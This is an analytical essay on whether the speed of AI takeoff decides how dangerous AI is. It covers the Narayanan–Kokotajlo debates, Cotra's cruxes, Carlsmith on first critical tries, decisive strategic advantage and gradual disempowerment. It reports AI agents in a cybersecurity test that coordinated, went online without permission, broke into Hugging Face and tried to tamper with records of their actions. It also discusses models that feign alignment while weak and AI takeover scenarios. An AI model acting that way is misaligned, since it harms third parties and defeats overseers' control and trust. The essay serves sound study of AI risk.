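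Takeoff came into the debate most clearly when Kapoor and Lifland discussed jobs. Kapoor expected people to keep an important role in monitoring AI and checking its work. Lifland expected that role to last only briefly, until AI became better than people at monitoring AI. Their underlying disagreement was about how long people will be able to supervise AI. Supervisors can learn from many mistakes if this period lasts for decades, but if it lasts for months, they may lose the job before they have learned to do it properly.

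The two still agreed that companies should disclose more about what their models could do, and that governments should be better prepared for shocks such as sudden job losses.

Takeoff is also easily confused with timelines. Kalish, for example, says that in the "fast takeoff" scenarios Narayanan and Kapoor reject, superintelligent models arrive in the next few years.

Narayanan and Kokotajlo got closer to the real disagreement a month later, in Bankless' *AI Debate* (2025). Both expected 2027 to look much like 2025 to most people. Kokotajlo thought that superintelligence, once it existed, would automate the whole economy in about a year rather than twenty. Narayanan doubted that AI could become vastly better than people at most tasks. He said computers can far outplay people at chess because chess rewards calculation, but a writer is limited by knowledge of the world and by disagreement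 over what good writing is.

Kokotajlo answered that AI would only have to be slightly better than the best people at everything. Narayanan asked why a slight advantage would lead to a dramatic acceleration. Kokotajlo replied that AIs doing research would also be much faster than people. His team estimated they would speed up AI research about 25-fold. In one method, the team imagined a company whose staff worked thirty times as fast but had only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of work. It then asked real researchers how much a shortage of computing power would slow them down, and reduced the thirtyfold gain accordingly. Such an estimate is only as reliable as the researchers' guesses about conditions they have never worked under, but it answers Narayanan's question.

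In November 2025 the two teams published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Both teams agreed that alignment was unsolved, and that AI would not be a normal technology if, within ten years, companies deployed systems that could do virtually everything top humans can do. They disagreed about what would happen once AI automated AI research. The AI Futures team expected progress to accelerate rapidly, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, might prevent this.

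Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept that alignment is unsolved but reject a hard takeoff. They disagree with the AI Futures team about safeguards as well as speed. They expect safeguards other than alignment to keep working on misaligned systems, whereas the AI Futures team expects those safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

### Weaker positions on both sides

Some popular positions on AI risk don't cover the speed of takeoff. They are weaker claims because they settle less, but they may well be true.

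A weak skeptic says that AI only predicts text, or that the talk of danger is hype. In his 2026 essay *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, Olle Häggström gives "stochastic parrots" and "glorified autocomplete" as examples of the first claim. He replies that the human brain is also made of atoms that understand nothing, so simple parts do not rule out an intelligent whole. His example of the second claim is a Swedish columnist who dismissed Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI building AI as crying wolf. Häggström thinks the company's motives hardly matter, because many independent researchers give the same warning. Their agreement is a good reason to take the warning seriously, though they can be wrong too.

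A strong skeptic gives reasons to expect that progress will be slow enough for people to correct their mistakes. Narayanan defends such a view in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, where he and Cotra discuss whether AI has to learn from real-world failures. According to *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, he said the most convincing evidence against him would be AI developing a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. It is hard to say what would count against the objection that AI "only predicts text", because that is compatible with almost any level of ability.

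People can easily substitute the weak version for the strong one. The host of Kapoor's 2026 talk at the Internet Archive introduced the subject by saying that AI in everyday life looks like "a word processor on steroids," but Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI to electricity.

A weak alarm warns only that AI may be dangerous. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction risk, which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed. It does not specify how AI would cause extinction or how quickly, so people with very different forecasts could sign it. Fisher and Severini note that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, treated it as a consensus among experts, even though experts were deeply divided over whether AGI would transform society at all.

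A strong warning about AI specifies a mechanism and a speed, as *AI 2027* does, which makes it easier to prove wrong. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and he later moved it to 2030. A warning that AI may be dangerous someday never needs such a revision, but a government cannot use it to judge whether it has ten years or ten weeks to prepare.

### Two other maps of the divide

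Fisher and Severini divide participants in the debate into transformationalists, who think AI will profoundly change society, and skeptics, who doubt it. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether technological progress will accelerate.

They also use "strong" and "weak", but to describe how certain someone is. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist because he considers the transformation inevitable, while Bostrom is a weak one because he considers it likely. Their strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think long-range forecasts are hardly worth making. A skeptic who forecasts a slow takeoff and says what evidence would refute that forecast would not be a strong skeptic in their sense.

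Fisher and Severini's question about acceleration is the closest to takeoff. It is whether new ideas appear faster than new obstacles, which would speed up progress, or more slowly, which would make it stagnate. They cite research by economists suggesting that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, which points toward stagnation. But their map is about technology in general, over very long periods. It puts Kokotajlo and the Christiano of 2018 in the same camp, since both expected AI to transform the world. It also has no clear place for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect a change on the scale of electricity but dismiss superintelligence.

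Häggström divides people who worry about AI into those who think it is too stupid and those who think it is becoming too smart. The first camp worries about chatbots that make things up and biased decisions on bank loans. The second, which includes Häggström, worries about AI replacing workers and eventually escaping human control. He once hoped the two camps could unite against the AI companies, since both want far-reaching regulation, but he now doubts that they have enough in common.

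This map separates people who take rapid AI progress seriously from people who don't, but it groups gradualists with those who expect a hard takeoff, because both think AI is becoming too smart. Yet Häggström's conclusion depends partly on speed. He wants to stop the race to superintelligence as soon as possible, because nobody can identify the last safe moment and people will stop either too early or too late. This argument is powerful if AI could go from manageable to uncontrollable in a few weeks. It is weaker if the change would take thirty years, because a government could wait for the first serious failures and still have years left to stop.

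## The argument that AI risk turns on takeoff speed

Häggström's case for stopping early depends partly on the speed of takeoff, and Cotra thinks many disagreements about AI do too. In "Not all short timelines are created equal", a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she argues that takeoff speed has "always been at the heart of the disagreement" about how dangerous AI is.

The argument behind this view has five steps:

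1. Developers make systems safe by trial and correction.
2. A hard takeoff leaves no time to correct, so alignment has to hold at the first dangerous system.
3. Laws, defenses and institutions respond over years.
4. A fast rise turns a lead of months into a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one actor, human or AI, to impose its will on everyone else.
5. A catastrophe is therefore much more likely if takeoff is hard.

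In September 2026, 22 researchers made a similar case to policymakers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). They argue that an intelligence explosion could outpace society, weaken human oversight of AI and upset the balance of power. The group includes neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

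### Cotra's three disputes

Cotra traces three familiar disputes to takeoff speed. One is whether the first country to develop AGI could dominate the others. She thinks it probably could if a six-month lead in AI put it centuries ahead in weapons technology.

Another question is whether misaligned AI could drive humanity extinct. Cotra says it could if it could easily create a "superplague" and then move itself into tiny self-replicating computers that keep running without people. An AI that still needed human workers to run its power stations and chip factories would have a strong reason to keep them alive, and a slower takeoff would probably prolong that dependence.

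The last dispute is whether to slow AI down. Cotra favors slowing it down if that gives people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before the technology of 2200 arrives. But if AI adds only half a percentage point to economic growth, people have much less to absorb, and slowing down mainly delays the benefits.

Her claim that speed explains these disputes rests partly on her guess that most skeptics expect no takeoff, and she cites no survey to support that guess. Narayanan and Kapoor fit her description fairly well. Her word "always" is harder to defend, since Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate was at least as much about who would be ahead as about speed.

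Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of AGI. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a fairly mild version of it.

Sarma and colleagues give takeoff a smaller role. They identify three main sources of disagreement among forecasters: whether current methods can produce AGI, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how quickly it will improve after reaching human level. They call the first "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". This is compatible with Cotra's view, because they are explaining why people expect AGI at different times, while she is explaining why people who expect it soon disagree about the danger.

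### Learning from weaker systems

AI companies already rely on trial and correction. They train, test and release a model, then fix some of the faults that users find. The faults can be serious. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Investigators could study the incident afterwards because the agents were not capable enough to stop them.

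Some technologies have to work the first time, however, and people sometimes manage it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. Engineers succeeded by first working in lower-stakes situations that were similar enough to teach them what they needed to know. Likewise, AI developers can learn how to prevent a takeover without going through one, by doing research, studying smaller failures and catching weaker systems that try to take over.

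Learning from weaker systems works only if they resemble the dangerous one, and an AI might behave differently when it is being tested. Carlsmith thinks it especially important that AI systems could work against attempts to learn about their motives. If a model behaves well only as a strategy while it is too weak to win, it could pass every test until it is strong enough. A slow takeoff gives researchers more time to find a test that would expose such a model, but repeating the tests they already have would not help.

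Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), explicitly relies on learning from each generation of AI before the next arrives. It assumes that general capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as computing power, research effort and data increase. The company's methods therefore need to work only on systems somewhat more capable than those it already has, rather than on arbitrarily capable AI.

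However, the assumption concerns these inputs, not calendar time. It would still hold if automated researchers produced ten generations of AI in ten weeks, each a little better than the last, but the safety team would have one week to learn from each.

### The first dangerous system

People often say that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". Carlsmith takes this to mean the first time AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. After that point, AI is no longer too weak to take over, so people are safe only if it does not choose to. Developers may not know when they have reached this point, and getting alignment right once is not enough, because they may go on to build even stronger systems.

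The argument about AI needs a separate reason to expect alignment to fail, because having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. Carlsmith points out that drinking from a bottle of water is also a critical try, since a person could not learn from the mistake if the water were deadly. People drink it anyway because poison is extremely unlikely.

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that people do not yet have a mature science of artificial minds, and that some parts of an AI's design will depend on a theory that has to work the first time the stakes are high. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to a soft takeoff too, because some system will be the first that could take over, however slowly AI improves.

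The speed of a takeoff affects how much people can learn before it ends. Suppose researchers need six weeks to find, understand and correct a fault. If they work on one fault at a time, a ten-year takeoff allows about 87 corrections, while a three-month takeoff allows two. The claim that there is "no time to correct" is therefore an exaggeration for many hard takeoffs, but two corrections may not be enough.

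AI could also speed up safety research. If corrections took a tenth of the time, researchers could make about 21 in three months. But they would then rely on AI to check AI, which Chan and colleagues consider an unsolved problem. They add that recent systems have become harder to oversee, and that people who do less of the research will have fewer chances to notice faults and less of the expertise needed to fix them. The position paper *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* tries to estimate how much automated research people would have to supervise.

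Ord expects self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or a company's own deliberations. It could also make each release a larger jump, so society would have no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A single unaligned AI could also deliberately corrupt all the systems that came after it. That would make an early mistake much more serious, since shutting down the original system would no longer be enough.

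### Slow institutions

Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards "can take years to establish". They estimate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if research remained as productive as in the past and no other bottleneck appeared. At that pace, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after twenty years' worth of progress at today's rate.

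AI would speed up some defenses too, but not equally. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. In cybersecurity, AI could help attackers and defenders at similar speeds, though an organization may still take weeks to install a fix that an AI wrote in a minute.

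The problem would remain even if AI were well aligned. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would have to make many decisions about new weapons, the resources of outer space and the rights of digital beings. These decisions would be hard to reverse, and governments might have to make them before seeing the results of earlier ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave such decisions to future AI, even if it is trustworthy.

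Governments can sometimes move much faster than usual. In March 2020, many closed schools and borders within days of deciding that covid was an emergency, mostly using legal powers and public agencies they already had. Similarly, a government that already had trained AI inspectors and the authority to shut down a data center could respond much sooner than one that first had to create an agency. The claim that institutions are slow is therefore most convincing for institutions that do not exist yet, and governments could weaken it by preparing early.

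### Decisive strategic advantage

How much a lead matters depends on how fast the leader is progressing. If one country is six months ahead of another in AI, and AI improves weapons at the ordinary pace, the lead hardly matters. If AI produces a century of progress each year, the same lead amounts to fifty years, about the difference between the armed forces of 1976 and those of 2026. In Cotra's example, six months becomes a lead of two centuries, which would require AI to produce 400 years of progress each year.

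Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence "would likely provide a decisive military advantage". Chan and colleagues are more cautious, but they think an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare.

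They also worry about power within countries. Courts, legislatures and rival companies can restrain a powerful actor only while it cannot vastly outthink and outmaneuver them. A small group with secret access to the best AI could use it to manipulate important officials. Later, a government that had automated its army and civil service would need fewer people's help to seize power.

But a lead in AI does not automatically produce a lead in usable weapons. The leader still needs factories and materials to build them, and its rivals will try to steal or copy the designs. A country with nuclear weapons may also be able to deter an attack even if the rest of its equipment is obsolete. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not gain control over the Soviet Union. The argument is fairly strong if AI puts one side's weapons fifty years ahead, but much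 weaker if the lead is only two years.

Even a lead that never becomes decisive can be dangerous, because a country that expects to be defenseless in six months has a reason to attack now. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the September paper, warns that the mere prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict.

AI systems could also gain a decisive advantage over people without any one of them being far ahead. Carlsmith distinguishes four cases:

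- One AI could take over alone.
- Several AI systems could take over if they coordinated.
- Many systems could seek power separately within a short period and together leave people powerless.
- The same thing could happen over a longer period.

A fast takeoff mainly increases the danger from a single AI. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI. But this might require other powerful AI systems, which could coordinate against people.

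Time also matters when AI systems act separately. If one escapes human control in January and another in July, people have six months to deal with the first. If they escape a few days apart, people may have to deal with both at once.

### The policies proposed in September 2026

Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far AI companies have automated their research, to develop ways to slow it down, and to prepare for the consequences if it accelerates anyway. They do not call for an immediate halt to AI development.

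They suggest that companies report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. Companies would also report incidents involving AI that they use only internally. Existing rules either do not cover internal use well or do not specify what companies should measure. Governments could go further by requiring independent evaluations before a company uses a new system internally, or by placing auditors inside companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at power plants.

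To control the pace, governments could require adequate safety measures before research continues, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. GovAI calls this "a speed limit on capabilities growth". Ord also mentions monthly speed limits, along with compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. Chan and colleagues want data centers to be able to pause particular research projects, and want some AI systems to run on networks with no outside connection.

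An agreement between countries would need a way to verify compliance, so they recommend developing the tools in advance. They also suggest that countries share information about incidents, hold war games and make clear how they would respond if a rival began a rapid scale-up. At home, governments could prepare emergency plans, fund better medical defenses and give citizens access to AI that helps them detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI by the state.

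Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse a badly designed speed limit by slowing every company except its favorite. A limit would also delay benefits such as new medicines.

Chan and colleagues are also uncertain about how much an intelligence explosion would change. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it surpassed people at most things, which would give society more time. Even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up other technologies much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time. They argue that governments should start preparing now because the possible harm is large and the time to prepare is short, but they do not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

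### When takeoff speed is a crux

A question is a crux for a person if a different answer would change that person's conclusion. Two people can disagree strongly about a question that is not a crux for either of them. Two hikers might argue about whether a bridge is eighty or a hundred years old, but neither will cross it if both can see that half of it has collapsed.

Whether takeoff speed is a crux depends on how much more dangerous a person thinks a hard takeoff would be. If *p* is the probability of a hard takeoff, the total risk is

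*p* × (risk if hard) + (1 − *p*) × (risk if soft)

Suppose Ana thinks the risk of catastrophe is 50% in a hard takeoff and 5% in a soft one. The numbers in this example are invented. If she gives a hard takeoff a 10% chance, her total risk is 5% + 4.5% = 9.5%. If she raises that chance to 60%, the total becomes 30% + 2% = 32%. Her estimate of the danger has more than tripled, even though she has not changed her mind about alignment.

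The same change has little effect on Ben, who thinks both kinds of takeoff are very dangerous, or on Chloe, who thinks neither is.

| | Risk if hard | Risk if soft | Total risk with a 10% chance of a hard takeoff | Total risk with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 32% |
| Ben | 50% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Chloe | 2% | 1% | 1.1% | 1.6% |

Suppose all three would support an international pause if they thought the total risk was above 20%. Ben supports it in both cases, and Chloe opposes it in both. Ana changes her mind once her probability of a hard takeoff passes one in three, so takeoff speed is a crux only for her. Cotra's claim is therefore about how many people in the debate resemble Ana.

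Other questions, such as the difficulty of alignment, can be cruxes for Ana just as takeoff speed is. Suppose she still gives a hard takeoff a 60% chance, but lowers her estimate of the risk in a hard takeoff to 10% because of a new alignment method. Her total risk falls from 32% to 8%, and she no longer supports the pause.

The four earlier steps of the argument give fairly good reasons to think, as Ana does, that a hard takeoff is much more dangerous. Researchers would have fewer chances to correct mistakes, governments would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared, and a small lead would be worth more. But these steps do not show that the risk in a soft takeoff is as low as 5%. If slow-moving dangers, such as a gradual loss of human control, bring that risk closer to Ben's 40%, speed matters much less.

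### Decisions that depend on speed

Even people who agree on the total risk may need to know how fast takeoff will be before they can choose what to do. For example, suppose the leading countries need six months to agree on a pause and can maintain it for only a year. In a ten-year takeoff, they would probably do best to wait until AI shows more of the faults they are worried about, because researchers would learn more from a year with those systems than from a year with weaker ones. If they started negotiating when a four-month takeoff began, it would be over before they agreed, so they would have to pause before takeoff and learn what they could from weaker systems.

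*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that coordination is probably easier now, while there are only a handful of leading AI companies. If a long, early pause let many more catch up, the takeoff that followed might be harder to slow down.

Either kind of pause requires some means of enforcing it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. The signatories warn that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask for the ability to slow development but do not say when it should be used.

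Takeoff speed also affects whether companies should publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable computers can run or modify the model, and the company cannot take it back. In a soft takeoff, publishing weights lets outsiders find faults while models are still fairly weak, and helps smaller companies and countries keep up. In a hard takeoff, publishing an AI that can do AI research could let many groups start improving it at once, before anyone had built defenses.

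This makes closed release look safer in a hard takeoff, but closed release also protects the leader's advantage. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power. Someone might therefore want the weights kept secret if they mainly fear that AI will escape human control, but want several rivals to have them if they mainly fear a dictatorship.

Buck Shlegeris argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that in a slow takeoff, many alignment problems will appear in weaker systems, and companies will work on them for their own reasons. Researchers worried about a catastrophe should then look for problems that companies are likely to miss. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious beforehand, so these researchers have to do most of the work themselves.

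The Global Priorities Project recommended trying to make takeoff slow, but focusing most current safety research on scenarios where it is fast. A slow takeoff would leave time for much more safety work later, so an extra year of research now would probably make more difference if takeoff turned out to be fast.

Some decisions depend much less on takeoff speed. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build up technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and channels for international coordination, whatever takeoff speed they expect. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a similar RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action", in which the United States spends money now to keep its options open because nobody knows how takeoff will go.

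Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they discuss would not be ready soon enough to help. A testing agency that needs five years to hire and train its staff would be useful in a takeoff that lasted twenty years, but it would open too late if AGI arrived in two years and takeoff lasted six months.

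## The danger that remains in a soft takeoff

Takeoff speed is a crux for Ana only because she puts the risk of catastrophe in a soft takeoff at 5%. Many people share the idea behind that figure, which is that slow dangers are the kind people know how to handle. *Why are we worried about ASI*, a question posted on a discussion forum, complains of a "bait and switch": people who ask what is so bad about a slow takeoff get a list of small problems much like those of other technologies, "which can be dealt with in normal ways". (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence.)

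### Why a soft takeoff might be safe

When a fault causes a few cars to crash, the carmaker recalls the model, and engineers change the design and test it again. In a soft takeoff, faults in AI would be corrected in roughly the same way, because AI systems would cause their first accidents while they were still weak. Victims would sue, and companies would lose money when the AI they used went wrong, so companies would pay for better safety. Voters would demand rules, and customers would drop the systems that misbehaved, leaving the better-behaved ones in use.

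Even deceptive AI should be noticeable early, because the first systems that tried to deceive people would probably be bad at it. Researchers could study those systems and learn to catch more skilled ones. Defenses would improve too. If attackers and defenders both got slightly better AI every year, a bank's security team would never face tools ten years ahead of its own.

On this view, there's not much reason to worry about superintelligence today. Someone who wants to make AI safer might even do better to invest their money now and spend it in twenty years, when researchers will know far more about the systems they are trying to fix.

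It is a good argument, and most technologies have worked out more or less like this. But it assumes that early accidents will look like warnings, that people will act on them, and that it won't be too late when they do.

### The shift away from hard takeoff

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the usual reply to the idea that a soft takeoff would be safe was that takeoff would not be soft. Many researchers have since argued that a soft takeoff could be dangerous too. MacAskill said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that many of the most prominent people no longer relied on Bostrom's arguments. He gave the example of Christiano, who expected many slightly misaligned AI systems to gain power gradually. MacAskill thought the new arguments had little in common with the old ones except their conclusion. If so, that is a little suspicious, because people who keep a conclusion after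 replacing all their reasons for it may never have held it for those reasons.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* replies that less has changed than MacAskill thought. Christiano largely agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about what happens once AI reaches human level, and has said that by then progress has "probably exploded". He disagrees with them about the years before that. The newer arguments add an earlier stage to the old story, and a catastrophe could begin there.

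This is a fair reply to Christiano, but it works less well against some later arguments, which do not require an intelligence explosion at any point.

### Kokotajlo's argument about leads

One newer argument is that a decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, does not require a sudden jump. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, with many projects selling and stealing each other's ideas.

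He then compared armed forces thirty years apart. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that Germany as it was in 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. A thirty-year lead would have been enough to dominate the world at several points since industrialization, but no country ever got that far ahead. If everything moves ten times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and at a hundred times faster, about four months. Technology companies already have leads like these. An AI company could operate on investors' money for years without selling its best work, and spies might not help its rivals much. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world even in a soft takeoff.

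Within months, Kokotajlo found a mistake in his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose two companies each gain 100 ideas a year, mostly from public research, and the leader is 300 ideas, or three years, ahead. If public research then speeds up and both gain 1,000 ideas a year, the follower needs less than four months to reach the leader's current position. By his own reasoning, the leader would need a three-year lead at that pace to gain a DSA, but the general speedup has cut its lead to about a tenth of that.

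"My original argument was wrong," he wrote. He thought the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because a lead shrinks automatically in any takeoff where most progress is shared. He still believed a company could dominate if it did about 30% of the important research itself at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

Christiano had agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company could gain control of its government without fighting it, through lobbying and activism, perhaps after the company's own AI systems had gained control of the company. This is possible, but it is a different argument, because it doesn't depend on being thirty years ahead of anyone. What is left of the original argument applies to soft takeoffs in which a few companies or countries do most of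 the research. Governments could make that concentration less likely, for example by funding public research or stopping the leading companies from merging.

### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Kokotajlo ended his review by saying that the disaster he now found most plausible was one Christiano had described in *What failure looks like*. That 2019 post describes two kinds of failure that might happen if AI spreads widely before anyone has solved alignment.

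The first comes from pursuing whatever is easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the one that works best. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it improves easily measured work faster than other work. An AI system that runs a police force might reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. Investors might own shares in very profitable companies while their AI advisers manipulate them into believing they have some influence.

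For a while, people would notice many of these problems and fix them. Christiano expects the fixes to become too complicated for people to design, so AI would have to design them too, again by pursuing something measurable. There might never be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong. Many would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals, and it would be hard to show that an AI system's goals were worse than those of an ordinary company or a corrupt official.

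The second failure involves AI systems that seek influence and, like the models Carlsmith worries about, behave well only while they are weak. Eventually a war, natural disaster or large cyberattack might cause many automated systems to fail at once, when people depend on them too much to recover. A soft takeoff could therefore end in a sudden collapse. Christiano thinks a faster takeoff makes both failures worse, but he wrote that he was scared "even if we have several years".

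One objection to the first failure is that life in most countries has improved even though companies and governments have long chased crude measures. Schools teach to the test, for example, and police forces manipulate their crime figures. Life has improved partly because the people doing the work can usually tell when a measure has become meaningless, and some of them complain or talk to a journalist. That protection would weaken as AI took over their jobs.

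The second failure depends more on alignment. If researchers cannot find influence-seeking systems while those systems are weak, the extra years of a soft takeoff mostly give them time to spread. Kokotajlo described the result as a coup, in which powerful AI systems decide together that it is time to stop taking orders.

### Gradual disempowerment

In Christiano's second failure, AI systems seek power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power.

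Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems need human work. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyer earns money by working too. Labor has received about 60% of US economic output for more than a century.

If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, workers no longer receive most of the income. Companies that keep people in charge lose customers to companies that put AI in charge. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want, and it can use AI to influence what they think. Young people expect this and stop training for jobs that may disappear, which makes AI harder to do without. Voters could try to stop the process, but the companies that gain from it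 would use their new wealth to shape laws and public opinion.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer through shares or government payments but make fewer and fewer of the important decisions. This change is hard to notice because the economy looks healthy throughout. In the more severe outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and ordinary families cannot afford basic goods even though the economy is richer than ever.

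Aligning each AI system with its owner would not prevent this, because an AI that helps a company replace its staff is doing what the owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The danger could begin well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams get more done but their work reflects human values less, important work may move away from what people want even though people are still officially doing it.

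In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that accounts like this leave out the opposition and include only feedback that makes the danger worse. He argues that people who lost their jobs and influence would protest, form parties and pass laws. They might start early, since people also respond to what they expect, like customers who withdraw their money because they think a bank will fail. He makes the same objection to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "boiling frog" scenario, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses.

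Jedlička is surely right that people would resist, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance may fail because AI would already have weakened the means of resisting, such as strikes, elections and an independent press. Jedlička's alternative is not very reassuring either, since he expects major social conflict before or during the spread of AI.

Oil-producing countries are a partial comparison, because their governments can fund themselves with oil money and need less from their citizens. Many are dictatorships, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive if they come first, and a soft takeoff would leave more time to build them. However, Norway's economy still needs workers, and a fully automated economy might not.

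### Why small steps are hard to stop

A soft takeoff probably would not have a single dangerous moment whose timing was known in advance. The first atomic test was such a moment, and physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated beforehand whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Physicists at CERN did something similar before switching on a new particle collider. A hard takeoff might also have such a moment, perhaps when a company first hands its research over to AI.

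Instead, each new system would be slightly more capable than the last, and the last one would have done no great harm. Suppose a company releases fifty models in a row and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

No release looks worse than the one before it, so it is hard to say which one a regulator should have blocked. Each safe release also makes the people who objected look like alarmists. This is partly fair, because a good safety record is real evidence, but it is weak evidence about a danger that appears only once AI passes a certain level.

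People also check a system less once it has a good record. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's arithmetic, though most people would check a new colleague's. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might lose control in steps too subtle for anyone to detect until people have already given up their authority. It suggests tracking human control over time, much as statisticians track other long-term trends, so that people notice a decline before its worst effects occur.

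AI might be harder to give up than earlier dangerous technologies, because an economy that depended on it might have no substitute. Governments phased out leaded gasoline and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but scientists could measure the harm and companies had substitutes to sell. If a city replaced its bus drivers, clerks and accountants with AI over fifteen years, it could not bring them back in a month, because many would have retired and nobody would have trained their successors.

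Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once AI systems do most of the world's work, almost everyone doing anything will be an AI that does not want people to undo the change. A soft takeoff gives people more time to react, but they may be able to do less each year.

### The Hugging Face break-in

If the hopeful argument is right, a small accident will lead people to correct the problem. This can be checked against the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face.

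Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its models had carried it out. The damage was limited, but Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Observers called the attack the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

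OpenAI let three outside investigators, including Cotra, work at its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the hack as a security problem and later as a case of misalignment, in which models resorted to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. It was the most severe such case OpenAI had found. The model mainly responsible was a research model for internal use only, so no customer could have discovered the fault first.

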